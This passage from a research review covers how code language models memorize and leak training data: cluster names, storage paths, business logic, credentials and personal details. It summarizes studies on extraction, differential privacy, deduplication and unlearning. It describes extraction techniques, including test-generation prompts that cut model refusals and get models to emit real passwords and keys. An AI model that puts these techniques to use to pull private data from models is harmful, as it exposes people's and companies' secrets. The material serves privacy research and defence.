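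Model size had a much weaker effect. In the Java experiment, the results for repeated passages with 100-token beginnings differed by only five percentage points across a fivefold range of model sizes. Studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Salerno and colleagues found that smaller models were more vulnerable to extraction of their fine-tuning data, while Catal and colleagues found that memorization increased with size, which agrees with most research on pre-training. The two experiments used different models, programming languages and training settings, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

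### Licence text and data carriers

Salerno and colleagues also sorted 2,000 recovered samples by hand. The kinds of content that the models were most likely to memorize were licence text and "data carriers", meaning code that mainly holds values, such as a dictionary. Licence text is public and reveals little. Data carriers matter more here, because a configuration file is essentially a dictionary. The invented company might keep the settings of a training run like this:

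```python
RUN = {
    "cluster": "heron-west",
    "queue": "long",
    "processors": 512,
    "save_every": 750,
    "store": "/vol/heron/base",
}
```

The keys come in a fixed order and recur in every file of this type, so a model can learn them as easily as it learns the text of a licence. Values such as `heron-west`, like the name `heronio`, are almost impossible to guess, so the model can get them right only by memorizing them.

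How well the model memorizes each value would depend on how often the value changes. A company with one main cluster would repeat the cluster's name in hundreds of files, while the number of processors might differ from run to run. The model would then learn the name and a typical range of processor counts, but might not be able to match a count to a particular run. This is an inference from the duplication results, since the Java files came from public projects and weren't configuration files for training runs.

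### What fine-tuning overwrites

Fine-tuning also made pre-training data harder to recover. The 15-billion-parameter model completed 54.9% of a test set of passages from that data before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. Licence text was the most likely to be lost, possibly because the Java files had their own licence headers, which start with similar words but continue differently.

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store the older passages, and its objective does not reward the model for keeping them. But the model could fail this test after losing only a little, because a single wrong token makes a 50-token ending count as a failure. If every token had the same chance of being right, a fall from 98.8% to 97.1% per token would reduce the completion rate from 54.9% to 23.5%. The same fall would reduce the chance of getting a three-token library name right from 96% to 92%. Real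 passages are less uniform, since a model usually goes wrong at a few difficult points.

For a company, this means the order of training matters. A model may forget code used only in pre-training during later stages, but it has had no further training in which to forget code from the last round of fine-tuning before release.

### Which data survives feedback training

*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google, 2025) follows training data from fine-tuning through reinforcement learning. Between these two stages, developers train a separate reward model to score completions the way human users would, and reinforcement learning then uses its scores as feedback.

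The test data consisted of 6,554 short Python programs, written by a larger Google model so that no real person's information was involved. In about 1,500 of them, Pappu and colleagues replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, so each path appeared in about 15 programs. The rest of the test used ordinary lines of code. They counted a line as memorized if the model nearly reproduced it and a reference model did not.

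They found that the risk depended heavily on the stage at which the data entered:

| How the data was used | Ordinary lines memorized | Invented file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model only | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training, 2-billion-parameter model | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training, 7-billion-parameter model | 19.5% | 0.6% |

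Direct preference training is a popular shortcut that skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected completions, so the model can memorize the preferred text. A reward model provides only a score, which carries very little information about the wording of any example. The prompts used in reinforcement learning were also fairly safe because the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes.

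In a separate run, the model memorized 319 of the ordinary examples during fine-tuning and retained 43 to 47% of them after reinforcement learning on other data. Pappu and colleagues write that memorized examples survived "in the majority of cases", although the measured share is slightly under half.

The model retained the file paths better, but how well depended on a setting that penalizes it for drifting from its fine-tuned version. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of completions. That figure didn't change with a strong penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with a very weak one. The paths are the closest thing in this experiment to a company's storage locations, because both are short strings that recur in otherwise different programs. However, as in an extraction test, the prompts were the actual text surrounding the training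 examples.

In one failed reinforcement learning run, with the penalty set very low, the model ended up answering every prompt with `#`, the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Between 40 and 50% of the lines in that part of the data were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. The model picked up the habit of writing comments without learning any of their wording. A model could learn a company's conventions in a similar way if the graders, whether people or tests, consistently gave higher scores to code that followed them.

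### Removing duplicates

The simplest defence is to remove repeated code before training. The gap between repeated and unique passages in the Java experiment suggests that this would greatly reduce long copies. If a company has forty nearly identical launch scripts and trains on only one, the model has far fewer chances to memorize the parts they share.

Deduplication usually works on whole files, though, and different files can still share many lines. Catal and colleagues removed exact and near-duplicate files from their training data, but their models still memorized licence text more than anything else, and import statements more than any other type of code. Both recur at the beginnings of files that otherwise have little in common. Deduplication can also miss code that does the same thing but is written differently.

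A convention is the extreme case of repetition across files. The ten thousand calls to `heronio.put` are in ten thousand different functions, and the company can't delete them without deleting the code it wants the model to learn from. It could replace the name `heronio` with a neutral one everywhere, but then the model would suggest the wrong name to the company's engineers.

### How differential privacy works

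Differential privacy is a training method that limits and blurs the influence of each single example. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra snippet. For any set S of possible results of training, the guarantee is:

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection at smaller values, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is ignored, ε = 0.1 means adding one snippet can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. For ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, for ε = 4 it is 55, and for ε = 10 it is about 22,000. At the higher values the guarantee alone is weak, so researchers also have to test how well the method works in practice.

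Developers get the guarantee by changing how the model learns. Normally, each training step averages the corrections calculated from a batch of examples and applies the result to the model. Under differential privacy, the program calculates each example's correction separately and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size. It then averages the corrections, adds random noise and updates the model. It also tracks how much of the privacy budget the training has used.

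### Memorization and coding ability at each privacy level

Catal and colleagues tested this on six code models from three families, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on 25 popular Python repositories created after the newest model was released, which contained 1,346 files and 2.6 million tokens after deduplication. They fine-tuned each model four times, once normally and once at each of three privacy levels.

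They then gave the models the first halves of 3,000 passages from the training data, each 100 tokens long. Each model had five attempts per passage, and close matches counted as well as exact ones. Passages that a model could complete before fine-tuning didn't count. To measure coding ability, they used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and 45 problems based on the training repositories.

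| Privacy level | Memorization, compared with normal fine-tuning | Success on coding problems | Prediction of unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | Sharply lower | No significant difference | Slightly worse |
| ε = 1 | Significantly lower | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
| ε = 0.1 | Significantly lower | No significant difference | Significantly worse |

Memorization didn't differ significantly between the three privacy levels, so the mildest setting provided almost all of the benefit. At ε = 10, memorization fell by about 70% for licence text and about 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and if-statements.

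"No significant difference" is a weak result because the tests compared only six pairs of models. With six pairs, the test Catal and colleagues used can reach significance only if all six models change in the same direction, so it could have missed a moderate loss of coding ability in most of them.

Liu and colleagues did find a substantial loss. They fine-tuned four models on programming tasks with worked answers, and at ε = 4 the models' success rates on HumanEval were between 5.5 and 20.7 percentage points lower than after normal fine-tuning. The training data probably explains the difference from Catal and colleagues' result. Worked answers directly teach a model to solve problems like those in HumanEval, so there is a larger gain for noise to reduce than with a small collection of ordinary source files.

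Liu and colleagues' PrivCode method reduces the loss by training in two steps. A small model trains on the private code under differential privacy and then generates new code. A larger model trains on the best of that code without added noise. The original privacy guarantee still holds because the larger model never trains on the private code. With PrivCode, the loss on HumanEval was between 4.3 and 14 points, and none of the planted details leaked.

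### Why protecting single snippets doesn't hide a convention

The guarantee compares training with and without one snippet. If ten thousand snippets contain `heronio.put`, removing one barely affects the model, so it can learn the name without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers groups of snippets, but it weakens quickly as the group grows, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε) for *k* snippets that share a secret. At ε = 0.1, a single snippet can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. That limit rises to about 22,000 times for a hundred snippets, and for ten thousand it is a number with more than 400 digits.

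The training procedure leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the noise in each step is about as large as the biggest correction one example can make. The correction from a function that appears once in the training data is then at most about as large as the noise. If 50 examples in a batch push the model towards `heronio`, their combined push can be up to 50 times as large as the noise. The next batch pushes in the same direction, while the noise is random and largely cancels out over many steps.

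Developers of differentially private models acknowledge this limit. Google Research's *VaultGemma* describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's privacy guarantee covers single sequences of text, and Google notes that the model can generally still provide information that appears in many sequences. *PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends protection from the code to the accompanying instructions, which can also contain private information, but the protected unit is still one instruction with its piece of code.

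The best practical evidence comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues fine-tuned the company's 4-billion-parameter completion model on its internal Kotlin repositories, for research only. They trained one version normally on 8 million examples and another with loose differential privacy (ε of about 30) on 80,000. They tested how closely each version's completions matched internal code that neither had seen.

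| | Before fine-tuning | Normal fine-tuning | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code (out of 100) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Longest run of matching lines (score from 0 to 1) | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| Quality according to another model (0 to 1) | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |

The private version achieved 92% of the normal version's improvement in overlap and 70 to 73% of its improvement on the other two measures. The test code was new to both versions, so they can't have improved by memorizing it and must have learned patterns that JetBrains's repositories share. Grigorenko and colleagues didn't examine which patterns. Some of the gain could come from general formatting habits or from adapting to the length of typical completions, but the names of internal libraries and the usual ways of calling them would be an obvious source.

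It was much harder to tell whether a particular snippet had been in the private version's training data. An attack designed to detect this scored 0.901 against the normal version and 0.606 against the private one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Grigorenko and colleagues credit differential privacy, but the private version was also trained on a hundredth of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

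Two results suggest that differential privacy can protect more than it guarantees. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, even details planted 100 times didn't leak at ε = 4, although the formula for groups guarantees no useful protection in that case. In the other experiment, memorization of import statements, where internal library names appear, fell by about 100%. But that test measured whether a model could reproduce a 50-token stretch of a particular file, which usually means several imports in the right order. A model could fail it and still import `heronio` whenever it needs to save something. The name of a common internal library would also appear far more than 100 times. Somewhere between a hundred and many thousands of repetitions, a model presumably starts to learn a string despite the noise, but neither experiment shows where.

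A company could in principle extend the guarantee to its conventions by treating its entire codebase as a single example. With a small ε, the model would have to behave almost as if it had never trained on the company's code. It would reveal very little about `heronio`, so it would barely help an engineer who needed to use it.

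## Code rewritten but doing the same thing

The extraction tests on Java files counted a success only when the model's text matched the original. A company's pricing rule that a model rebuilt with new variable names and a different loop would not have counted, although a competitor could use it just as well. In June 2026, Meeus and colleagues at Meta and Imperial College London measured how often models produce such rewrites by running the original and the model's version of each function.

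### Choosing functions worth protecting

The researchers took Python, Java, C, Rust and Go functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models. Most functions reveal nothing about their owner, so the researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to select those whose logic the owner would reasonably expect to stay confidential. They instructed it to accept business rules, unpublished algorithms and operational thresholds, and to reject textbook algorithms, homework and standard machine-learning training code. Between 7 and 10% of the functions passed, and the researchers kept up to 5,000 per dataset.

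Each prompt contained the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. Two models then each wrote the rest of the function. The target model had been trained on the function, and the reference model was usually an earlier checkpoint of the target.

### Running both versions

Code from a real project rarely runs on its own, because it depends on other files, libraries or a database. When the researchers ran Python functions in isolation, only 2.2% gave a usable result. Having a language model write the missing imports and definitions raised this to 12.8%. They therefore used a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which could build stand-ins for missing parts and retry after errors. It reached a conclusive result for about 90% of functions.

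For each function, the agent designed ten inputs, ran both versions on each, and recorded everything an observer could see, including return values, errors, printed text and changes to files. Call the original function x, the model's version x\*, and the inputs I₁ to I_N. The similarity score is the share of inputs for which the two records are identical:

SIM(x, x\*) = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x\*, Iₖ)]

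Exec is the record of one run, and the bracket equals 1 if the records match and 0 if they don't. Eight matches on ten inputs give a score of 0.8. To prevent easy matches, at least eight inputs had to run without error on the original code, and together they had to execute 80% of its lines.

A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The target model's version scored at least 0.8 for similarity of behaviour.
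- The same version scored below 0.75 for similarity of text. The researchers used BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share.
- The reference model's version scored below 0.8 for similarity of behaviour.

### Commission rates in three Bulgarian cities

The paper's main example is a function that calculates a salesperson's commission from a city and a sales volume. The original has hard-coded rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Varna, the rate is 4.5% on sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% above that. The prompt contained only the signature, `calculate_commission_rate(city, sales_volume)`, with its data types, so it included no city names or rates.

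OLMo 3 32B, the target model, wrote a function with the same three cities and sales thresholds as the original, and 11 of its 12 rates. The one wrong rate was for the smallest sales in Sofia, where the model put 5.5% instead of 5%. The original looked up a list of thresholds and rates for the city and looped through it, while the model's version stored four rates per city and chose between them with a chain of if-statements. The model also left out the original's checks for unknown cities and negative sales. The text similarity was only 0.26, but the outputs matched on 80% of the inputs, just enough to count as doing the same thing. The reference model invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its outputs matched on none of the inputs.

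Programming skill alone would not produce those rates, so the target model must have learned them from its training data. But they are not a company's secret, because the same table appears in an exercise in SoftUni's *По-сложни проверки* ("More complex conditions"), a set of slides for beginners at a Bulgarian programming school. The filter should have rejected the function as homework. Several of the other published examples also look like exercises, such as a speeding rule that allows drivers an extra 5 on their birthday.

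The exercise probably explains why the model learned the table so well. Many students would have put their own solutions online, and Meeus and colleagues found other versions of the function in the training data, with similar logic but a different structure. The example therefore shows that a model can rebuild specific logic from many differently written versions, but not that a single private function would leak.

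### How often it happened

| Model | Code tested | Functionally memorized |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | Five languages | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Five languages | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |

For OLMo 3 32B, the rate was highest in C and Rust, at 3.4%, and half that in Java and Go. As with near-verbatim copying, the smaller OLMo model memorized less. StarCoder and CrystalCoder are older and write fewer working functions of any kind, which may partly explain their low rates.

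Near-verbatim copying, measured with the same prompts and reference models, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of functions. An audit that checked only for copied text would therefore miss a leak at least as large as the one it found. For OLMo 3 32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that matched in behaviour.

Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that matched in text did not behave the same way. In one case the model reproduced a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word, but replaced a hard-coded access key with the name of a variable. Every test run then gave a different result from the original, so the similarity of behaviour was zero. A person reading the output would still have learned how the original worked, so running the code can also miss leaks.

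The strict cutoff for text accounts for part of the 92.2%. On one set of Python functions, the researchers loosened the cutoffs until each text measure wrongly flagged 1% of the functions that behaved differently. The measures then caught 26 to 29% of the true matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge whether two functions encoded the same logic, caught 68% at the same false-positive rate. True matches made up about 2% of this set, so roughly four in ten of the matches Claude flagged would be false.

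A lab could use a judge like this to pick out suspicious functions and then run only those. Running every function would be slow but possible. At two minutes each, 30 agents working in parallel would need about five days for 100,000 functions.

### Memory or better programming

Some of the measured memorization may be better programming, since OLMo 3 32B solved 51% of the problems in HumanEval and its reference checkpoint only 37%. One possible case is a Go rate limiter, which stops users from sending too many requests. The original refills an allowance as time passes, caps it, and admits a request if at least one unit is left. The target model wrote the same logic, and the reference model reversed it. But the design is well known, so a model that had become better at Go could have written it without remembering this function. The commission rates are much stronger evidence because they are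 arbitrary.

Another weakness is that some of the reference models had already been trained on the code in question, which makes the rates too low. StarCoder's extra training on Python, for example, used files that were also in its pre-training data. If the earlier checkpoint had already memorized a function, the comparison didn't count it. This problem is easier to avoid with private code, since a company can usually find a comparable model that was never trained on its repositories.

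The percentages cover only functions that the filter's 8-billion-parameter model classified as confidential, and the homework exercise shows that the model made mistakes. Multiplying these rates by the size of a company's codebase therefore wouldn't give the number of functions that would leak.

Most of the prompts also contained real code from just before the function, which an outsider couldn't supply. An outsider could more easily come up with a signature alone, since someone who needed a commission calculator might well call it `calculate_commission_rate`. The models in the study were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Meeus and colleagues leave open how that training would change the result.

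### Many versions of the same logic

The researchers counted each function's near-duplicates in the training data to find out what makes a function likely to leak in this way. Textual near-duplicates share many five-token sequences, while semantic duplicates do much the same thing but are written differently. The researchers found the semantic duplicates with an embedding model, which turns each piece of code into a list of numbers so that code with a similar meaning gets similar numbers.

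The averages below are for Python functions and OLMo 3 32B:

| What the model wrote | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Functions that the model reproduced in different code had six times as many semantic duplicates as functions it didn't reproduce, but few textual duplicates. In all five languages, a statistical model that included both counts showed that textual duplicates mainly predicted copied text, while semantic duplicates predicted copied behaviour.

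This is a correlation, and the groups in the table include functions that the reference model could write too. Logic that many programmers have written is often easy to guess, so some of the same pattern would appear without any memorization. The researchers didn't compare models trained with and without the duplicates, so the size of the duplicates' effect is unknown.

Other research makes a causal link plausible. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, semantic duplicates push their parameters in the same direction during training. A capable model would then learn from a hundred differently written versions of a rule almost as if it had seen one version a hundred times. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye also found that near-copies of text add to memorization at about 0.8 of the rate of exact copies, according to a summary in *Merlin* (2026).

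### Why research code might be exposed

An AI lab's research code probably contains many versions of the same logic, because each experiment needs a training loop and researchers tend to start from one that already works. In *Clones in Deep Learning Code*, Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues (2021) compared 79 open-source deep-learning projects with 79 traditional ones and found more copied code in the deep-learning projects, most of it spread across different files. They sorted the copies from six projects by hand and found 36% in code that builds a model and 19% in code that trains one. They looked for copied and edited text, so their figures don't include loops that different people wrote from scratch.

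A training set that includes a repository's history contains still more repetition. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code, rising to 89 in mature projects. Exact deduplication removes none of these copies, because each version differs slightly from the last. A standard tool for finding near-duplicates reduces the total to about two.

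That tool compares text, so it would remove few separately written versions. Suppose forty researchers at the invented company have each written their own training loop. One puts the saving rule in a function like `save_step`, another writes it directly into the loop, and a third builds a small class for it. All forty loops save every 750 steps, skip dry runs and write to `/vol/heron`. Text deduplication would keep most of them, and each one kept would make the model more likely to reproduce the rule. An outsider who asked the model for a training loop might then get that rule in code that matches no file at the company.

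This is an inference that Meeus and colleagues didn't test. Their filter excluded standard data loading, training loops and evaluation code, so the measured rates don't apply directly to training code. Excluding it was reasonable because most of a training loop is public knowledge and any capable model can write one. Only the company's own choices would reveal anything. As with the values in configuration files, these would mainly be choices that stay the same across experiments, such as a saving interval that everyone at the company uses.

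### Removing duplicates and retraining

Meeus and colleagues suggest semantic deduplication, which groups pieces of code by embedding and keeps only one or a few from each group. They didn't train a model on data cleaned this way, so nobody knows how much it would help. Chopra notes that such methods have been applied to web text but not to code histories.

Finding the duplicates is also difficult. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a search of about 250 gigabytes of training data found, on average, a few semantic duplicates of each competitive programming problem. Code with higher embedding similarity was more likely to be a true duplicate, but similarity alone wasn't enough to identify one. Lowering the similarity cutoff would therefore catch more duplicates but also delete more useful code. The method also compares whole pieces of code,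 so it could miss a saving rule shared by two otherwise different programs.

The alternative is to remove the memorized logic after training. The researchers tried this on 275 Python functions that OLMo 3 32B had memorized, 65 of them as text and 210 as behaviour. One method lowered the probability of the memorized code. Three others used direct preference training, with the memorized function as the rejected answer and a replacement as the preferred one.

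All the methods made the model less useful. Usefulness was the average of two coding benchmarks and a measure of how closely the model's other outputs resembled its earlier ones, with the original model at 1. The reference model scored 0.65. Lowering the probability of the memorized code could reduce memorization to the reference model's level, but usefulness fell to about 0.75. Using the reference model's answers as replacements gave much the same result, and using different attempts by the target model left usefulness at about 0.80. Some of these losses may be harmless changes of style, because a third of the score measures resemblance to earlier outputs.

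Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the best replacements, which were new functions with the same signatures. With these, the model kept more than 0.9 of its usefulness while memorization fell. The paper describes the rewrites as functionally equivalent in its main text, but its appendix required them to behave differently. The appendix's requirement makes more sense, because an equivalent rewrite would preserve the logic that the training was supposed to remove.

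Behavioural similarity fell faster than textual similarity, which may make the treatment look more successful than it was. If retraining changed one branch of the commission function, its outputs could stop matching the original's even though most of the rates remained in the code.

All four methods also need a list of the functions the model has memorized. A lab could make one by prompting the model with function signatures from its own repositories. But if the model had learned from forty different loops to save every 750 steps, retraining it on the listed functions might not stop it from using the same interval in a new loop.

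## Credentials, addresses and personal details in generated code

Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys and e-mail addresses in their code, and models trained on that code can output them. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) also counts directory structures and logged information as private content in code, but most researchers have looked for credentials and personal details. One of the memorized strings that Yang and colleagues found was a public IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) with a username and password, which comes close to a leaked infrastructure detail.

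Credentials, addresses and personal details are short, arbitrary strings, like a company's cluster names and storage paths. A model can easily invent one that looks right, so anyone counting leaks has to separate recalled strings from invented ones.

### Personal details from the model behind early Copilot

In *CodexLeaks* (2023), Niu, Mirza and colleagues tested Codex, the OpenAI model that powered early versions of GitHub Copilot. They prepared 512 prompts, each a piece of code or a comment that called for a personal detail, such as an address, a diagnosis or a password. They made most of the prompts by filling in templates with different names and languages, wrote 80 by hand and took 62 from real files on GitHub. They collected five responses to each prompt.

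The researchers then used an automatic filter based on the probability Codex assigned to its answers, since a model tends to give memorized text a high probability. This left 1,443 of the 2,560 answers. They searched GitHub for these and kept the 124 that had between 1 and 100 matches, because a string with more matches is unlikely to be private. Two of the researchers read the matching files and confirmed 43 leaks, or 1.7% of all answers.

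The automatic filter contributed little to the evidence for the 43 leaks, which comes almost entirely from the search and the reading. When Niu and colleagues tested the filter on CodeParrot, whose training data is public, 16% of the answers it kept were memorized, compared with about 14% of all answers.

Of these leaks, 33 were identifying details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, 6 were private information such as medical records, and 4 were secrets such as passwords. Niu and colleagues suggest that secrets were rarer because GitHub warns users who upload them. The most common specific detail was date of birth, with 15 leaks. These are also the weakest evidence, since a century has only about 36,500 dates and a model could produce a real one by chance.

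In 30 cases, the detail belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt, often someone who appeared nearby in the same file. Configuration files also put many details side by side, so a request about one setting might lead a model to reveal nearby ones too, although Niu and colleagues didn't test this.

Knowing some of the training data didn't seem to make leaks much easier to extract. The templates produced leaks in 1.8% of answers and the prompts from real GitHub files in 1.6%, but the second figure is based on only five leaks.

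### Asking models to write tests

Programmers routinely ask models to write unit tests, and a test for a function that handles customer records needs a sample customer. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this task to look for leaks in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now well behind the best models.

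The researchers asked each model to write functions that handled personal details, and then to write 6,000 test cases for them. To discourage placeholders like "John Doe", they included realistic formats and fragments in the requests, some taken from leaks found in earlier runs. Another model discarded implausible values. The researchers then searched GitHub for the remaining strings, again keeping those with 1 to 100 matches. They counted a leak as confirmed only if the matching file used the string as real personal data, not as an example or test value.

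| Stage | Codex, 2023 | GPT models, average | DeepSeek models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers or test cases requested | 2,560 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Not refused | Not reported | 3,642 | 4,146 |
| Kept by the automatic filter | 1,443 | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | 124 | 302 | 195 |
| Confirmed leaks | 43 | 106 | 80 |
| Confirmed leaks as a share of requests | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

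The final percentages are close, but the two studies used different prompts and filters, so they don't show that leakage has stayed the same since Codex. The newer counts are also approximate. Totals for individual models range from 75 to 128, and the three GPT models average 111, not 106.

The GPT models leaked account names most often, about 28 per model, while the DeepSeek models most often leaked e-mail addresses, about 24 per model. The GPT models also produced an average of 13 confirmed passwords and 8 secret keys each.

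The fragments in the requests make the experiment less like ordinary use, and some of the confirmed strings may have come from those fragments instead of the model's memory. Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment without the fragments and still recovered 58% of the leaks the full method had found. When they also removed the realistic programming scenarios, they recovered 34% with requests for tests. A developer who just asks for tests would probably still see some leaks, but fewer than the table suggests.

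Asking for tests also reduced the share of requests the models refused from 70% to 35%. Without that step, the method recovered only 23% of the leaks.

### Recalled strings and invented ones

A GitHub match proves more for some strings than for others. A Google access key ends in 35 random-looking characters, which allow about 10^63 combinations, so a model that outputs a real key must have copied it from somewhere. A common username could match by chance, and neither study used a reference model to estimate how often that happens.

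A string with no match may or may not be a leak. Niu and colleagues point out that its owner may have deleted the file containing it since training, GitHub's search may have missed it, or the model may have made it up. In the test-writing study, only 5 to 7% of the plausible strings were confirmed as leaks. The rest were inventions, harmless examples and perhaps real details that nobody could trace.

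Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting the strings themselves. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on code containing access keys they had created. Simple queries recovered an average of 28 to 44 of every 100 keys, depending on the model. The type of key mattered even more: the queries recovered 51 to 59 of every 100 Google keys but only 4 to 14 of every 100 OpenAI keys, probably because OpenAI's keys are much longer. A more elaborate method recovered somewhat more, but only 2 to 24% of the plausible candidates it produced were planted keys, and the rest were invented.

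Zhao and colleagues also obtained a few keys from recent commercial models and found the same keys in public code on GitHub. They didn't check whether the keys still worked.

A model's own probabilities can help distinguish real keys from invented ones. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 real and 100 invented Google keys generated by StarCoder2. For real keys, the model gave the first few tokens lower probabilities, but by the tenth it gave each token a probability above 0.9. The probabilities for invented keys stayed scattered. This may be because the first tokens determine which memorized key the model reproduces, and the rest follow from memory.

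Nie and colleagues used this pattern to guide five open models towards real secrets. The models produced 2,684 plausible strings, and 1,076 of them (40%) either worked or appeared on GitHub. Companies usually hide most of these probabilities from outsiders, but an AI lab could run the same check on its own model.

Another approach is to ask about people who don't exist. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for the e-mail addresses of 200 real employees of Enron, whose internal e-mail is public, and 100 fictional ones. They left out every real address that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, because a model could guess it without memorizing it. Such guesses are a problem for this research. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports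 that leaked addresses overlapped heavily with cues in the prompts, and suggests that even the word "mail" may have made models more likely to produce Gmail addresses.

Zhang and Mireshghallah then gave the models reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no e-mail addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1's recall of the real addresses rose from 15.5% to 37%. Recall also rose in the run they tracked throughout training, which used the smaller Qwen3-8B, and that model never produced any of the made-up addresses. By contrast, Pappu and colleagues had found that a code model lost more than half of its memorized lines during reinforcement learning on other data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the opposite results, but a lab can't assume that later training will suppress what a model has memorized.

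### Leaks during ordinary programming tasks

Most of these experiments tried to elicit private details. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) also tested whether such details appear in answers to ordinary requests. They gave programming and mathematics problems to two versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and searched the answers for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and secret keys from that data. For comparison, they removed private details from training code and asked the models to fill them in.

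| Requests that produced a private string from the training data | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, ten attempts each | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| Training code with details removed, ten attempts each | About 1.9% | 2.41% |

With one attempt per task, at most 0.05% of ordinary requests led to a leak, and no answer to an ordinary request contained a secret key. Some of the counted leaks may be coincidences, because Rabin and colleagues treated any 11-digit number starting with 1 as a possible phone number, and a calculation could produce one.

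The tasks also gave the models little reason to output private details. Unlike a test for a customer database, code that converts units or finds the area of a shape doesn't require an e-mail address. Models might output a company's storage path when asked for code that saves a model's state, because the code has to save it somewhere, but probably not when asked to sort a list.

### Hostnames, storage paths and cluster names

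None of these studies measured how often a model reveals a company's real hostnames, storage paths or cluster names, so applying their results to such names is an inference. Two experiments with planted strings tested something similar. In Pappu and colleagues' test, a fine-tuned model reproduced invented file paths half the time when it saw the surrounding code. Liu and colleagues planted private details in the training data and then gave the models programming tasks. A planted IP address never appeared in the models' answers when the training data contained 5 copies of it, but it appeared an average of 26 times per model with 10 copies and about 32 times with 100.

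Infrastructure names can be expected to leak more readily than credentials, mainly because they are repeated more often. A storage path has to appear in every script that uses it, while a password should appear in very few files, and companies try to remove it from those. The path may also appear in written instructions, and in a later experiment Liu and colleagues found that planted strings leaked most when they occurred in both the instruction and the code.

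Infrastructure names are also harder to remove before training. Many access keys have a fixed format that a program can recognize. The newer OLMo model's training data came from a collection that had been filtered for such patterns, and 91% fewer of its code files contained e-mail addresses and 65% fewer contained secret keys than in the older model's data. The number with phone numbers, which the filter apparently didn't cover, rose by 16%. A name like `heron-west` has no fixed format, so a company would need a list of its own names to find it.

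Such names are also harder to detect in a model's output. The methods used by Niu et al. and Ge et al. required a match on public GitHub, so they would have missed a storage path that existed only in private code, as would Copilot's filter.

An invented string, though, can reveal almost as much about conventions as a recalled one. Zhang and Mireshghallah had good reason to exclude addresses that followed a standard pattern, since they were measuring memory of individual people. But a model that applies a company's pattern to a new employee still reveals the pattern. Suppose a model trained on the invented company's code writes a launch script for a cluster called `heron-north`, which doesn't exist. A search of the company's repositories would find no match for the name, but the script would show how the company names its clusters.

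## Which libraries and tools coding agents choose when nobody tells them

A model can reveal a convention through its default choice of library, language or setting, even without recalling a string like `heron-west`. Researchers have measured defaults for public tools, which anyone can recognize in a model's code. Their results show how stable these defaults are and allow a rough test of whether the defaults can be traced to the company that made the model.

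### Popular libraries and too much Python

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues tested eight models of the GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 generation. They gave each model 525 Python tasks and asked for code that used an external library, without naming one.

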